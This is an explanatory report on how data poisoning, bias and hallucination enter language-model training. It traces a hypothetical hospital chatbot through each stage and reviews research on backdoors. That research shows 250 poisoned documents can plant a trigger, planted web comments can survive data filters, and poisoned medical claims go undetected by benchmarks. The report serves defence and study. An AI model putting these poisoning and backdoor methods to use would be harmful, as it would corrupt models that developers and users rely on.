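# Controlling data poisoning, bias and hallucination while AI models are developed

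## How a language model is built, and where the three faults enter

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes in some words, calculates which words are likely to follow, and repeats the calculation until it has produced an answer, a letter or a piece of code. Companies build chatbots, search assistants and software agents on this ability. The model picks its words using billions of numbers, called weights, rather than rules written by a programmer. A training procedure adjusts the weights repeatedly until the output fits a large body of examples. Defects in the examples, or in the way the procedure scores the output, can pass into the weights, where developers can't remove them by deleting a faulty line of code.

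Data poisoning is deliberately placing material in training data to change how the model behaves. Bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes groups or viewpoints, judged against a stated standard. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact.

A hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions about appointments and medicines. It buys one from a software firm, which built it on a language model that another company trained. The software firm and the model company are both developers ("providers" in European Union law), meaning organisations that train a model or build an AI system. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to its customers. This hospital is invented, but the arrangement is ordinary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of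 a customer-service chatbot that one company designs using another company's model.

### From web pages to a base model

Most companies keep their training data private. The Allen Institute for AI published the data for Olmo 3, which it released in late 2025. The model is small compared with the leading commercial ones, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document every stage of its construction in *Olmo 3*.

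They began with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which held 252.6 billion documents. Any page that someone puts on the web may end up in such an archive, so an outsider can poison the data at this stage without access to the developer's computers, as *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out.

Programs then filtered out spam, adult sites, badly garbled pages and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates cut these to 9.7 billion. Another program scored each remaining page for quality, and the team included the best pages up to seven times in the final mix. The scoring program was trained to recognize quality from examples of good text, including chatbot conversations and explanations from a Reddit forum, so pages that resembled those scored well.

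Such choices decide whose writing a model learns from. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) cites earlier audits of web corpora showing that filters disproportionately removed text associated with minority identities. A filter meant to remove junk can therefore introduce bias, and it may still let through poisoned text that reads like ordinary prose.

The finished mix came to 5.93 trillion tokens. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. About three quarters of the tokens came from web pages and 14 per cent from academic documents; Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied 0.04 per cent.

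Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches the model to predict this text. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains the method with the sentence "The cat sat on a mat". The model receives the first five words and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Suppose "mat" gets 0.1. The training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability (−ln 0.1, or about 2.3), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. If the probability of "mat" rises to 0.5, the penalty falls to about 0.7. Pretraining repeats this process to lower the average penalty over the whole corpus.

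The penalty depends on which token came next in the text, not on whether the text was true. Training uses the same calculation to update the weights for a well-checked fact, a stereotype or a planted lie.

The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, was trained this way on about 5.5 trillion tokens, followed by shorter runs on selected mathematics, code and long documents. The work took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips and produced a base model. Base models are generally not yet fit for practical use, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Given a patient's question, a base model may produce four more questions, because questions on web pages often come in lists.

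### From base model to assistant

Post-training is all the later training that turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. For Olmo 3 it took about nine days and began with fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The arithmetic is much the same as in pretraining, but the examples are now requests paired with good answers. The version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers learned from about 2.25 million of these pairs.

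Other AI models, including the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, wrote most of those answers. The team then removed examples with faulty or unfinished reasoning. It also removed examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values. Without that step, the slant of one developer's model could have entered another developer's training data.

Poisoning is harder for a stranger at this stage because it requires access to some part of the developer's pipeline. How much harder depends on where the data comes from. Developers often gather requests and answers from paid crowdworkers or open-source contributors, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that attackers can get in this way because such contributions are difficult to vet. Olmo 3's mix included some 6,600 prompts from OpenAssistant, a collection written by volunteers. An attacker could contribute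 to a collection like this, though nothing suggests that anyone tampered with these prompts.

Preference tuning makes a model favour the answers that human or AI judges rate higher. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to one request, and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. The developer then trains the main model to maximise, on average, *r* − β*D*, where *r* is the predicted rating, *D* measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their values before this stage, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The *D* term stops the model from drifting into odd text that the reward model happens to rate highly. Olmo 3 used direct preference optimisation, which takes less computation. It learns from pairs of better and worse answers and needs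 no separate reward model.

The model learns to give the kind of answers its judges prefer. If they prefer fluent, confident answers to hesitant ones, they will push the model towards sounding confident, whether or not it has grounds to be. AI judges are cheaper and faster than human ones, but they may pass on their own biases.

In reinforcement learning, the model tries answers or actions, and training adjusts it towards those that score well. A program often does the scoring, for instance by running code the model wrote or comparing its sum with the known result. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states that this method cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. If a model never abstains, that is, never declines to answer by saying something like "I don't know", training cannot reinforce abstention. Training also does not encourage abstention if the scoring program marks "I don't know"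 as wrong.

Developers order these stages differently. Olmo 3 went through preference tuning before reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5, a model that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre published in October 2026, went through them in the reverse order. Some developers of reasoning models and agents skip preference tuning.

### Testing, release and adaptation

Apertus also shows what a developer checks before release. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists a test for social stereotypes, factual questions about real things, and questions about things that do not exist, which the model should decline to answer. It also reports how often the model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would never hallucinate but would be useless. A related property is calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is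 right. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 70 per cent confidence, about 70 per cent are correct.

The Apertus team then checked each release candidate by hand and gave outside testers early access. A single risk can stop a release if it is likely and serious enough. The manual checks cover harmful health advice and defamation of private individuals, both of which would matter to the hospital. Still, Xu and colleagues concede that benchmark tests show how often failures occur but not why.

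Tests may show even less when the poisoning is a backdoor, which is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. A tester who doesn't know the trigger, and doesn't happen to use it, sees the model behave normally.

Developers release models in two main ways. With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and customers send text there and get text back. The developer can watch for misuse, change the model or cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run them. The Apertus team asks people to accept a use policy before they download its models, which also gives the team a way to send them updates, but it cannot itself replace a copy already on a hospital's computer.

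An outsider can have a model's weights and still know little about its training data. Islam and Zaman audited the documentation of 41 model releases. None of the 27 that were open-weight but not fully open was documented well enough for an outsider to reproduce the training data.

The software firm now adapts the model. It writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions for every conversation, and connects the chatbot to the hospital's leaflets and opening hours. It may also fine-tune a copy on past exchanges with patients; as Ramakrishnan explains, closed developers can allow this without handing over the weights. Faults can enter at this stage too. A tampered file among the past exchanges would be poisoning on a small scale. If those exchanges came mostly from patients who write fluent English, the chatbot may serve other patients worse. This would add to the weakness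 that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes in languages that are rare in the training data.

### Three causes behind one wrong answer

Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells a patient that two medicines are safe to take together. Poisoning, bias and hallucination could each have produced this same answer. Someone may have planted the claim on web pages before the model company collected them. The training data may have been mostly about younger patients, for whom the combination does little harm. Or the data may have hardly mentioned the two medicines together, and the model produced the likeliest-sounding sentence.

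The three faults have different causes. Poisoning requires an adversary. Bias can arise without ill will, from a skewed record or a badly chosen target, meaning the quantity that training or scoring rewards. Even without poisoning or bias, a model would still hallucinate, because some facts appear too rarely in text for it to learn them statistically. In *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction, classing hallucination as mainly a problem of reliability rather than security. But they also count noisy or biased data among its common causes, so the categories overlap.

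The three terms describe different kinds of thing. Poisoning is something a person does, bias is a pattern that shows only when someone compares many answers across groups or viewpoints, and hallucination is a property of a single statement. One sentence about two medicines can therefore be a hallucination, result from poisoning, and be one instance of a bias against older patients. An attacker might even aim to cause bias directly, a possibility that *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) examines.

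The right remedy depends on the cause. Training a model to abstain when it is unsure should help with facts that were rare in its training data. It will probably do little against a planted claim that appeared many times, because repetition makes a continuation more likely and raises the model's confidence. Telling the two apart requires inspecting the training data, which the hospital cannot do.

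The table sets out, for each stage, where a fault can come in and who is placed to deal with it.

| Stage | Faults that can enter | Who can see them | Who can correct them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Poisoning by outsiders; bias from a skewed record | Model company; outsiders only if it publishes the data | Model company |
| Filtering | Bias, if filters drop some groups' writing | Model company | Model company |
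| Pretraining | Hallucination; poison and bias pass into the weights | Model company, mostly through tests | Model company, by retraining or, in part, by later training |
| Fine-tuning | Poisoning through contributed data; bias from the people or models that wrote the answers | Whoever does the fine-tuning | Whoever does the fine-tuning |
| Preference tuning | Judges' biases; a taste for confident falsehoods; poisoned ratings | Model company | Model company, by changing judges or their instructions |
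| Reinforcement learning | Hallucination, if scoring favours guesses; bias from a poor target | Model company | Model company, by changing the scoring |
| Testing | None new, but earlier faults can escape notice | Model company and outside testers | Model company, by holding back the release |
| Release | None new, but open weights allow others to add some | Users, in the output | Model company if the model is closed; otherwise each holder of a copy |
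| Adaptation | All three, through instructions, documents or fine-tuning | Software firm and hospital | Software firm and hospital |

The hospital chose the chatbot and hears the complaints, and the software firm wrote its instructions, but only the model company can inspect and correct what went wrong at most of the stages. This leaves open who should pay if the patient is harmed, and who should have had the duty to prevent it, since the hospital is closest to the patient but knows least about the model.

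## The 250-document experiment: how little poisoned text a backdoor needs

Before October 2025, researchers usually measured pretraining data poisoning by the percentage of the data that the attacker controlled. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1 per cent, or a billion tokens in every trillion. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training. The simplest, which made a model write gibberish in response to a trigger, worked even at 0.001 per cent.

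If a backdoor needs a fixed percentage of the training text to be poisoned, larger models should be safer, because developers train them on more text. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens for each weight, which gives 12 billion tokens for a model with 600 million weights and 260 billion for one with 13 billion. An attacker who needs to poison 0.1 per cent must then plant 12 million tokens for the small model and 260 million for the large one. In the Olmo 3 mix, 0.1 per cent would be more than twice the amount of text from Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

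*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) had already given reason to doubt this, warning that an attack's success at a fixed percentage can depend strongly on dataset size. Zhang and colleagues couldn't settle the question because they trained models of every size on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the data rose and fell together.

### Seventy-two models

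In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. The team came from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using 20 tokens per weight, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, for a total of 24 combinations, with corpora ranging from 6 to 260 billion tokens. Because training involves chance, they ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

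The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was meant to write gibberish after a certain cue and write normally otherwise. An attacker could conceivably use this to make a chatbot useless whenever it retrieves a particular web page. The team chose this behaviour mainly because they could test for it during pretraining. A backdoor that unlocks dangerous answers is hard to detect at that stage, since a base model hasn't yet learned to refuse anything.

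The team measured gibberish using perplexity, which is the number *e* raised to the average penalty per token. If a model gives each token in a passage a probability of 0.1, the average penalty is about 2.3 and the perplexity is 10, as though the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Random text has higher perplexity than fluent text. The team had each model continue 300 excerpts of ordinary text, with and without the cue. They counted an attack as successful if the cue raised perplexity by more than 50, because by then the text was visibly garbled.

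One hundred poisoned documents weren't enough to backdoor any model, but 250 worked at every size. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned text made up 0.00016 per cent of its training data, or about one token in 620,000. The table compares this result with the older assumption, and its last column comes from the charts that Anthropic published with the study.

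| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% | Rise in perplexity late in training, with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 | about 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 | about 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 | about 400–500 |

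The smallest model had the most concentrated poison but showed the weakest effect. With 500 documents, the differences between the models nearly vanished, and all four sizes ended with a rise of about 355 to 460.

The timing of the backdoor's appearance also suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters most. The 7- and 13-billion-weight models began to produce gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the full run contained 250 or 500. The smallest model needed about 150 to 250, and this hardly changed when the team halved or doubled the amount of clean text.

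### The same pattern in other settings

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so the team tested a second behaviour on Pythia, an open research model whose developers had published copies saved partway through training. They resumed pretraining the 6.9-billion-weight version from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, but it needed more of them when many arrived in the same batch, the group of texts used for a single adjustment of the weights. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of separate adjustments matters too.

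They then tested a more serious behaviour in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a cue was present and to refuse them otherwise. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The team got similar results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. For the language switch, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80 per cent, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

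The required number of poisoned examples is nearly, but not exactly, constant. In the curves the team fitted to the fine-tuning results, it grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. On the GPT-3.5 curve, a hundredfold increase in data adds fewer than a dozen poisoned examples. The team acknowledges that other formulas might fit nearly as well. The learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model's weights, mattered much more. Lowering it from the highest to the lowest setting tested raised the requirement from 20 examples to 90.

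### Why the count can matter more than the share

Suppose the cue is a string of characters that appears only in the poisoned documents, where gibberish always follows it. A page about football doesn't contain the cue, so training on that page does little to change what the model does after the cue. Adding a billion such pages would make the poison a smaller share of the corpus, but it would add no examples of the cue followed by normal text.

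The near-constant count shouldn't be assumed to hold for every kind of poisoning. If someone plants a claim that two medicines are safe together, genuine pages about those medicines contradict it, and a larger corpus will probably contain more of those pages. The poisoned share of the corpus therefore remains a useful measure for such claims, as it does for general damage to a model's writing. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that a model's perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a power of the poisoned share.

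Even with a unique cue, the number of poisoned documents needed isn't guaranteed to stay constant, because models forget. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes how models gradually forget facts inserted into training as they train on other text. In a larger corpus the poisoned documents are further apart, so the model has more time to forget them. But larger models also learn more from each example, and in the main runs the models and their corpora grew together, so the two effects might have cancelled out. The runs with half and double the data make this less likely, though they cover only a fourfold range of data and the two smallest models.

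Later work suggests that clean data can even help a backdoor form. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model had written the lists while instructed to answer in German, and every request carried the same cue. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists without the cue, the model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the cue was present, and never when it was absent. Their explanation is that the task and the cue always occur together in the poisoned examples, so training on those alone can't establish which of the two goes with the hidden trait, answering in German. The clean examples show the task without the trait, so the model learns to link the trait to the cue.

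They summarise this in a formula:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*꜀))

*L* is how fully the trait appears on cue, from 0 to 1. The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are *n*ₚ and *n*꜀, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists tying the trait to the task and to the cue. As similar clean data grows, the last term approaches zero and *L* approaches 1/(1 + *c*/*n*ₚ), which doesn't depend on the number of clean examples. With *c* at 1,500, the researchers' illustrative value, 5,000 poisoned examples give a ceiling of 0.77 and 500 give 0.25. The formula reproduces the general shape of their results, but they haven't tested the effect in pretraining, and clean data unrelated to the task weakened the backdoor in some of their experiments.

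*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) studies a model small enough to solve exactly. If the system can only weigh fixed features of its input, a cue must be about 4.5 times stronger to work as well when the poison is 20 times rarer. If the system can learn new features, it learns to detect the cue, which then needs to be only about 2.1 times stronger. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changes in either case. This helps explain why dilution has so little effect, but it doesn't fully account for the experimental result, because the attacker in this theory still needs a stronger cue when the poison is diluted.

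### How far the result reaches

The figure of 250 documents was found for one simple behaviour in one set of training runs. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights, using a backdoor that affects how the model calls other software. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 examples, even when they made up 49 per cent of the data. Complex behaviour may need far more. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2,500 poisoned documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens made an agent run a planted command on only 1.4 per cent of test prompts, with 32 attempts at each.

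The largest model in the 2025 study had 13 billion weights, fewer than half as many as the larger Olmo 3. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend continues. The results are so flat that a sudden reversal just above that size would be surprising. However, nobody has published the experiment at the size of a leading commercial model.

The team also placed the poisoned documents in the corpus themselves, whereas a real attacker has to get the developer to collect them and then get them past its filters. This is sometimes cheap, and *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) estimated that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01 per cent of either of two large web datasets. Anthropic argues that access was always the attacker's main difficulty, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. Random gibberish is also easier to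 filter out than ordinary prose.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors by widely varying amounts. When the team continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the language switch faded slowly. The model also stopped reacting to strings that only resembled the cue, which would make the backdoor harder to find by accident. In the Llama experiments, when all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

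The team also tried a stand-in for safety training, using examples that taught the models to answer German questions in English. A hundred of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 to below 30 per cent, and a similar treatment nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. But the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose them so well. The team did not post-train the 72 gibberish models.

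### What a 1 per cent sample would find

A developer might check a corpus for poison by inspecting a random sample. If each document has a 1 per cent chance of selection, the probability that the sample misses all 250 poisoned documents is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 0.08. The sample therefore has about a 92 per cent chance of containing at least one poisoned document, and it contains 2.5 on average.

Those odds are good, but they require a sample of 2.6 billion tokens, which is 1 per cent of the 260 billion. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read it. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the sample holds 2.6 million documents. If the developer instead read 10,000 documents, the chance of finding even one of the 250 would fall to about 1 per cent.

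A program can scan the whole sample, but it may miss some poisoned documents. If it detects half the poisoned documents it scans, the chance of catching at least one drops from 92 to 71 per cent. If it also wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand, someone must separate the one or two poisoned documents it catches from about 2,600 false alarms.

The 92 per cent chance also depends on the developer sampling documents independently. If the developer instead samples whole websites and the attacker has put all 250 pages on one site, the chance of seeing any of them is 1 per cent. As corpora grow, the developer has to inspect more text to keep the same odds, while the attacker still needs about the same number of documents. A 1 per cent sample of Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion training tokens would be 55 billion tokens.

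Sampling still gives the defender a considerable advantage, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before the developer examines it. If a single document reveals the cue, the developer can quickly search the entire corpus for the other poisoned documents.

Without such a find, the developer depends on filters, and the more documents the attacker plants, the larger the share the filters must remove. A filter that removed 60 per cent of the 250 documents would have left 100, which were too few to create the backdoor in any run. If the attacker had planted 2,500, the same filter would have left 1,000, and the developer would have needed one that removed 96 per cent to leave only 100.

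## Planted web comments: what data filtering removes and what it lets through

Attackers can put text on the web without owning a website, because many sites let strangers comment. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much text planted this way would survive when developers clean web pages for training. They worked on copies of pages that Common Crawl had already collected and posted nothing on real sites. They replaced the comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the published cleaning software for Olmo 3.

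### From web page to training text

The method, which they call HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

*P*(included) = *P*(page has comments) × *P*(comment survives extraction) × *P*(page survives filtering)

The team found comments on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 sampled pages. The next step was text extraction, in which a program pulls the readable text out of a page's code and removes menus and other boilerplate. This step kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments.

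Rule-based filters drop pages from blocklisted addresses and pages with odd lengths, too many symbols or too much repetition. Of the pages with comments, 28.8 per cent passed. Language filters then drop pages that a program rates less than 65 per cent likely to be in English, along with pages that contain fewer than two everyday words such as "the". Of the remaining pages, 40.4 per cent passed. Finally, a quality classifier scores each page against a threshold for its topic. It passed 47.1 per cent of the pages that were left, so 5.5 per cent of the pages with comments passed all three stages. Deduplication made no difference, probably because the program compared whole documents, and two pages with the same comment under different articles are different documents.

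The full product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.0013, so if someone commented on every page with a comment section, about 0.13 per cent of crawled pages would carry planted text into the corpus. The planted text itself had little effect on filtering. With their original comments in place, 7.2 per cent of the pages passed, compared with 5.5 per cent with planted text, and Graf and colleagues don't consider the difference significant.

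Most attackers would need far less than that. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor. To get that many into the corpus, an attacker would have to try nearly 190,000 pages. Only 3.4 per cent of those would have comments, so the attacker would post about 6,300 times, which automated commenting could easily do.

The real number is probably higher. Only about 23 per cent of the pages with comment systems accepted posts from people without an account, and counting only those pages lowers the 0.13 per cent to about 0.03. Spam filters and moderators, which leave no trace in a page's code, would remove some of the rest. The attacker also can't know which pages Common Crawl will visit next. And a comment of about 50 tokens contains much less poisoned text than the documents in the 250-document experiment, which were more than 30 times as long.

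Anyone can pay to place advertisements on thousands of sites at once, but their text doesn't reach Common Crawl's archive. The page's code holds only an empty slot, which the reader's browser fills by running a script, and Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in the archive and found no text advertisements. They then loaded 10,000 pages with the scripts running. About three quarters of the slots filled with a sealed frame whose contents never became part of the page's text, and the little text that did appear was Google's own topic links and stray code. Sponsored articles differ because the site's owner puts them in the page itself, and the study excluded them.

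### Why well-written falsehoods pass

Quality filters score a page on how it reads, and a well-written false claim reads much like good text. Olmo 3's classifier also scores the page as a whole, so a good article makes a short comment below it more likely to pass. In one of the team's tests, a comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia passed the filter on a page that scored about 300 times the threshold for its topic.

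In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the same weakness using material from Poison Fountain, a service that protesters set up to feed faulty text and code to AI companies' crawlers. Three annotators checked 322 samples and found errors in 68 per cent. The filters published for StarCoder2, a model that writes code, let through 93.6 per cent of the service's code, compared with 95.0 per cent of ordinary code from the hosting site GitHub. Of the code samples the annotators checked, 66.5 per cent were faulty before filtering and 65.2 per cent afterwards.

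Less of the service's prose survived, between 0.1 and 50.8 per cent in three published pipelines. Most of the rejections came from a rule that most words must contain a letter, which removed genuine technical manuals at an even higher rate, so the filters weren't catching the errors. A filter for unpredictable text would not have helped either, because the poisoned prose was more predictable than ordinary filtered web text, with a median perplexity of 31 compared with 42. One learned quality classifier passed 42.6 per cent of the poisoned prose but only 11.2 per cent of real English pages straight from the crawl.

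A developer who raises the quality threshold will lose a lot of honest but clumsy writing, and may end up with a larger share of well-written falsehoods in the training data.

### What rewriting removes

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the filters. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, then checked what was left of four kinds of poison.

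Random gibberish survived filtering in 1.2 per cent of the documents and word-for-word repetition in 1.0 per cent. For a backdoor that pairs a cue with a harmful answer, the answer survived in 70.0 per cent of documents but the cue in only 6.7 per cent. An attacker who depends on an exact cue would need about 15 times as many documents to make up for the filtering. False claims that one company's products are better than another's survived in 65.3 per cent of documents.

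Rewriting therefore seems a useful defence against backdoors with an artificial cue but a poor one against plain lies. Graf and colleagues instructed the model only to paraphrase, and a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. A developer could also have the model check facts, but that would introduce the model's own errors, and the researchers didn't try it.

### Whether planted claims change a model

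The team used claims in its training experiment because they survive rewriting best. It pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text from the Olmo 3 corpus, using 40 tokens per weight. It mixed this text with short passages that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. The passages made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of the tokens.

To test a model, the team gave it a question it hadn't seen in training and two answers that differed only in which company they praised. The score is how often the model gave the higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's company. Clean models scored between 51 and 57 per cent. The team then fine-tuned every model into an assistant (instruction tuning), using examples that contained no poison. The table gives the rise in score over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

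| Weights | Base model, 0.001% poison | Base model, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison | Share of the effect left at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 14% |

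At the highest rate, poison shifted base models of every size by about 20 points. At the lowest rate the larger models shifted more, but they also trained on more poison because their corpora were larger. Two runs with similar amounts of poison allow a rough comparison. The 150-million-weight model trained on about 600,000 poisoned tokens at the 0.01 per cent rate and shifted by 16.0 points, while the largest model trained on about 520,000 at the 0.001 per cent rate and shifted by 11.2. For claims like these, diluting the poison with more clean data may somewhat weaken its effect, though the models also differ in size.

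Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the two largest models, where the remainder is so small that some of it may be chance. The passages that looked most like ordinary comments, without any question-and-answer labels, had no measurable effect on the largest model after tuning. However, the test compares probabilities, and a two-point shift may or may not show in the answers people read. The team also did not use preference tuning or reinforcement learning, which commercial models normally go through.

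The 520,000 poisoned tokens in the largest model's training data correspond to about 10,000 comments in the finished corpus. At the survival rates above, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments for that many to remain. If the effect instead depends on the poison's share of the data, an attacker aiming for 0.001 per cent of Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens would have to post about 30 million comments. Site owners and crawl operators would almost certainly notice a spam campaign that large.

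### Planted medical claims, and a check on the answers

Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025) got a less reassuring result in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. Their team used GPT-3.5 to write convincing medical misinformation and put it into copies of the Pile, an openly available training corpus. They chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and at first replaced 0.5 or 1 per cent of the material on the topics they attacked. TechSpot reports that the resulting models gave more harmful answers on those topics and also on medical subjects the team hadn't targeted.

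The team then reduced the share of false training data to 0.001 per cent, replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 false articles about vaccines, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The articles cost $5 to generate and increased harmful content by 4.8 per cent. Replacing the same share of the 2 trillion tokens behind Meta's Llama 2 would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. That projection assumes that the effect depends on the share of false text, which is plausible for claims that genuine medical writing contradicts.

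The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks, so testing didn't expose the problem. Neither instruction tuning nor careful prompting repaired them. The failed repairs conflict with the results for company preferences, but the two experiments used different corpora and different measures. One counted harmful statements in the models' answers, while the other compared the probabilities of two prepared sentences. Neither experiment shows how much of the poisoning's effect later training would remove from a leading commercial model.

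Alber and colleagues therefore built a program that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The program picks out the medical terms in an answer, compares the phrases that connect them with the links in the graph, and flags phrases that the graph doesn't support. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the research took place, the check caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content in a simulation.

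Such a check needs neither the training data nor the weights, so the hospital with the chatbot could run it without the model company's help. It should also be as likely to catch a drug interaction the model invented as one an attacker planted. But it would miss about 8 in 100 harmful statements, and the 91.9 per cent figure doesn't measure how often it flags sound advice. It also can't check anything its database doesn't cover, and the database must be updated as treatments change.

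### Controlling where data comes from

Developers can also judge text by its source. Graf and colleagues suggest using extraction software that removes comments or filters them separately, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Developers could also compare successive copies of a page and treat newly added user text as riskier. The team hasn't tested these measures, and developers would lose some valuable user-written text by using them. Site owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people post and moderating comments. The publishing software WordPress runs on 85 per cent of the pages with comments, so safer default settings there would protect much of the web.

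In 2023, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* covered two other ways to poison training data. The first involved image datasets that consisted of web addresses and captions. Each user downloaded the images from those addresses, so if a domain had expired, a stranger could buy it and serve different images. The paper proposed publishing a cryptographic hash with each address. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so the download program can discard images that don't match.

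By the paper's 2024 revision, six datasets had adopted hashes, and the researchers had added a checking option to the most popular download tool. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version still had no hashes. One reason may be that hashes also reject harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The researchers looked for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain attack and found none.

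The second opening was Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots taken on a predictable schedule, so a false edit made just before a snapshot could stay in it permanently. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have inserted false edits into 6.5 per cent of English articles this way, ignoring bans and limits on editing. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5 per cent of them from such edits. Delaying the snapshot's release by a day to include trusted editors' corrections would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50 per cent to 90 per cent. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't record that it adopted either remedy.

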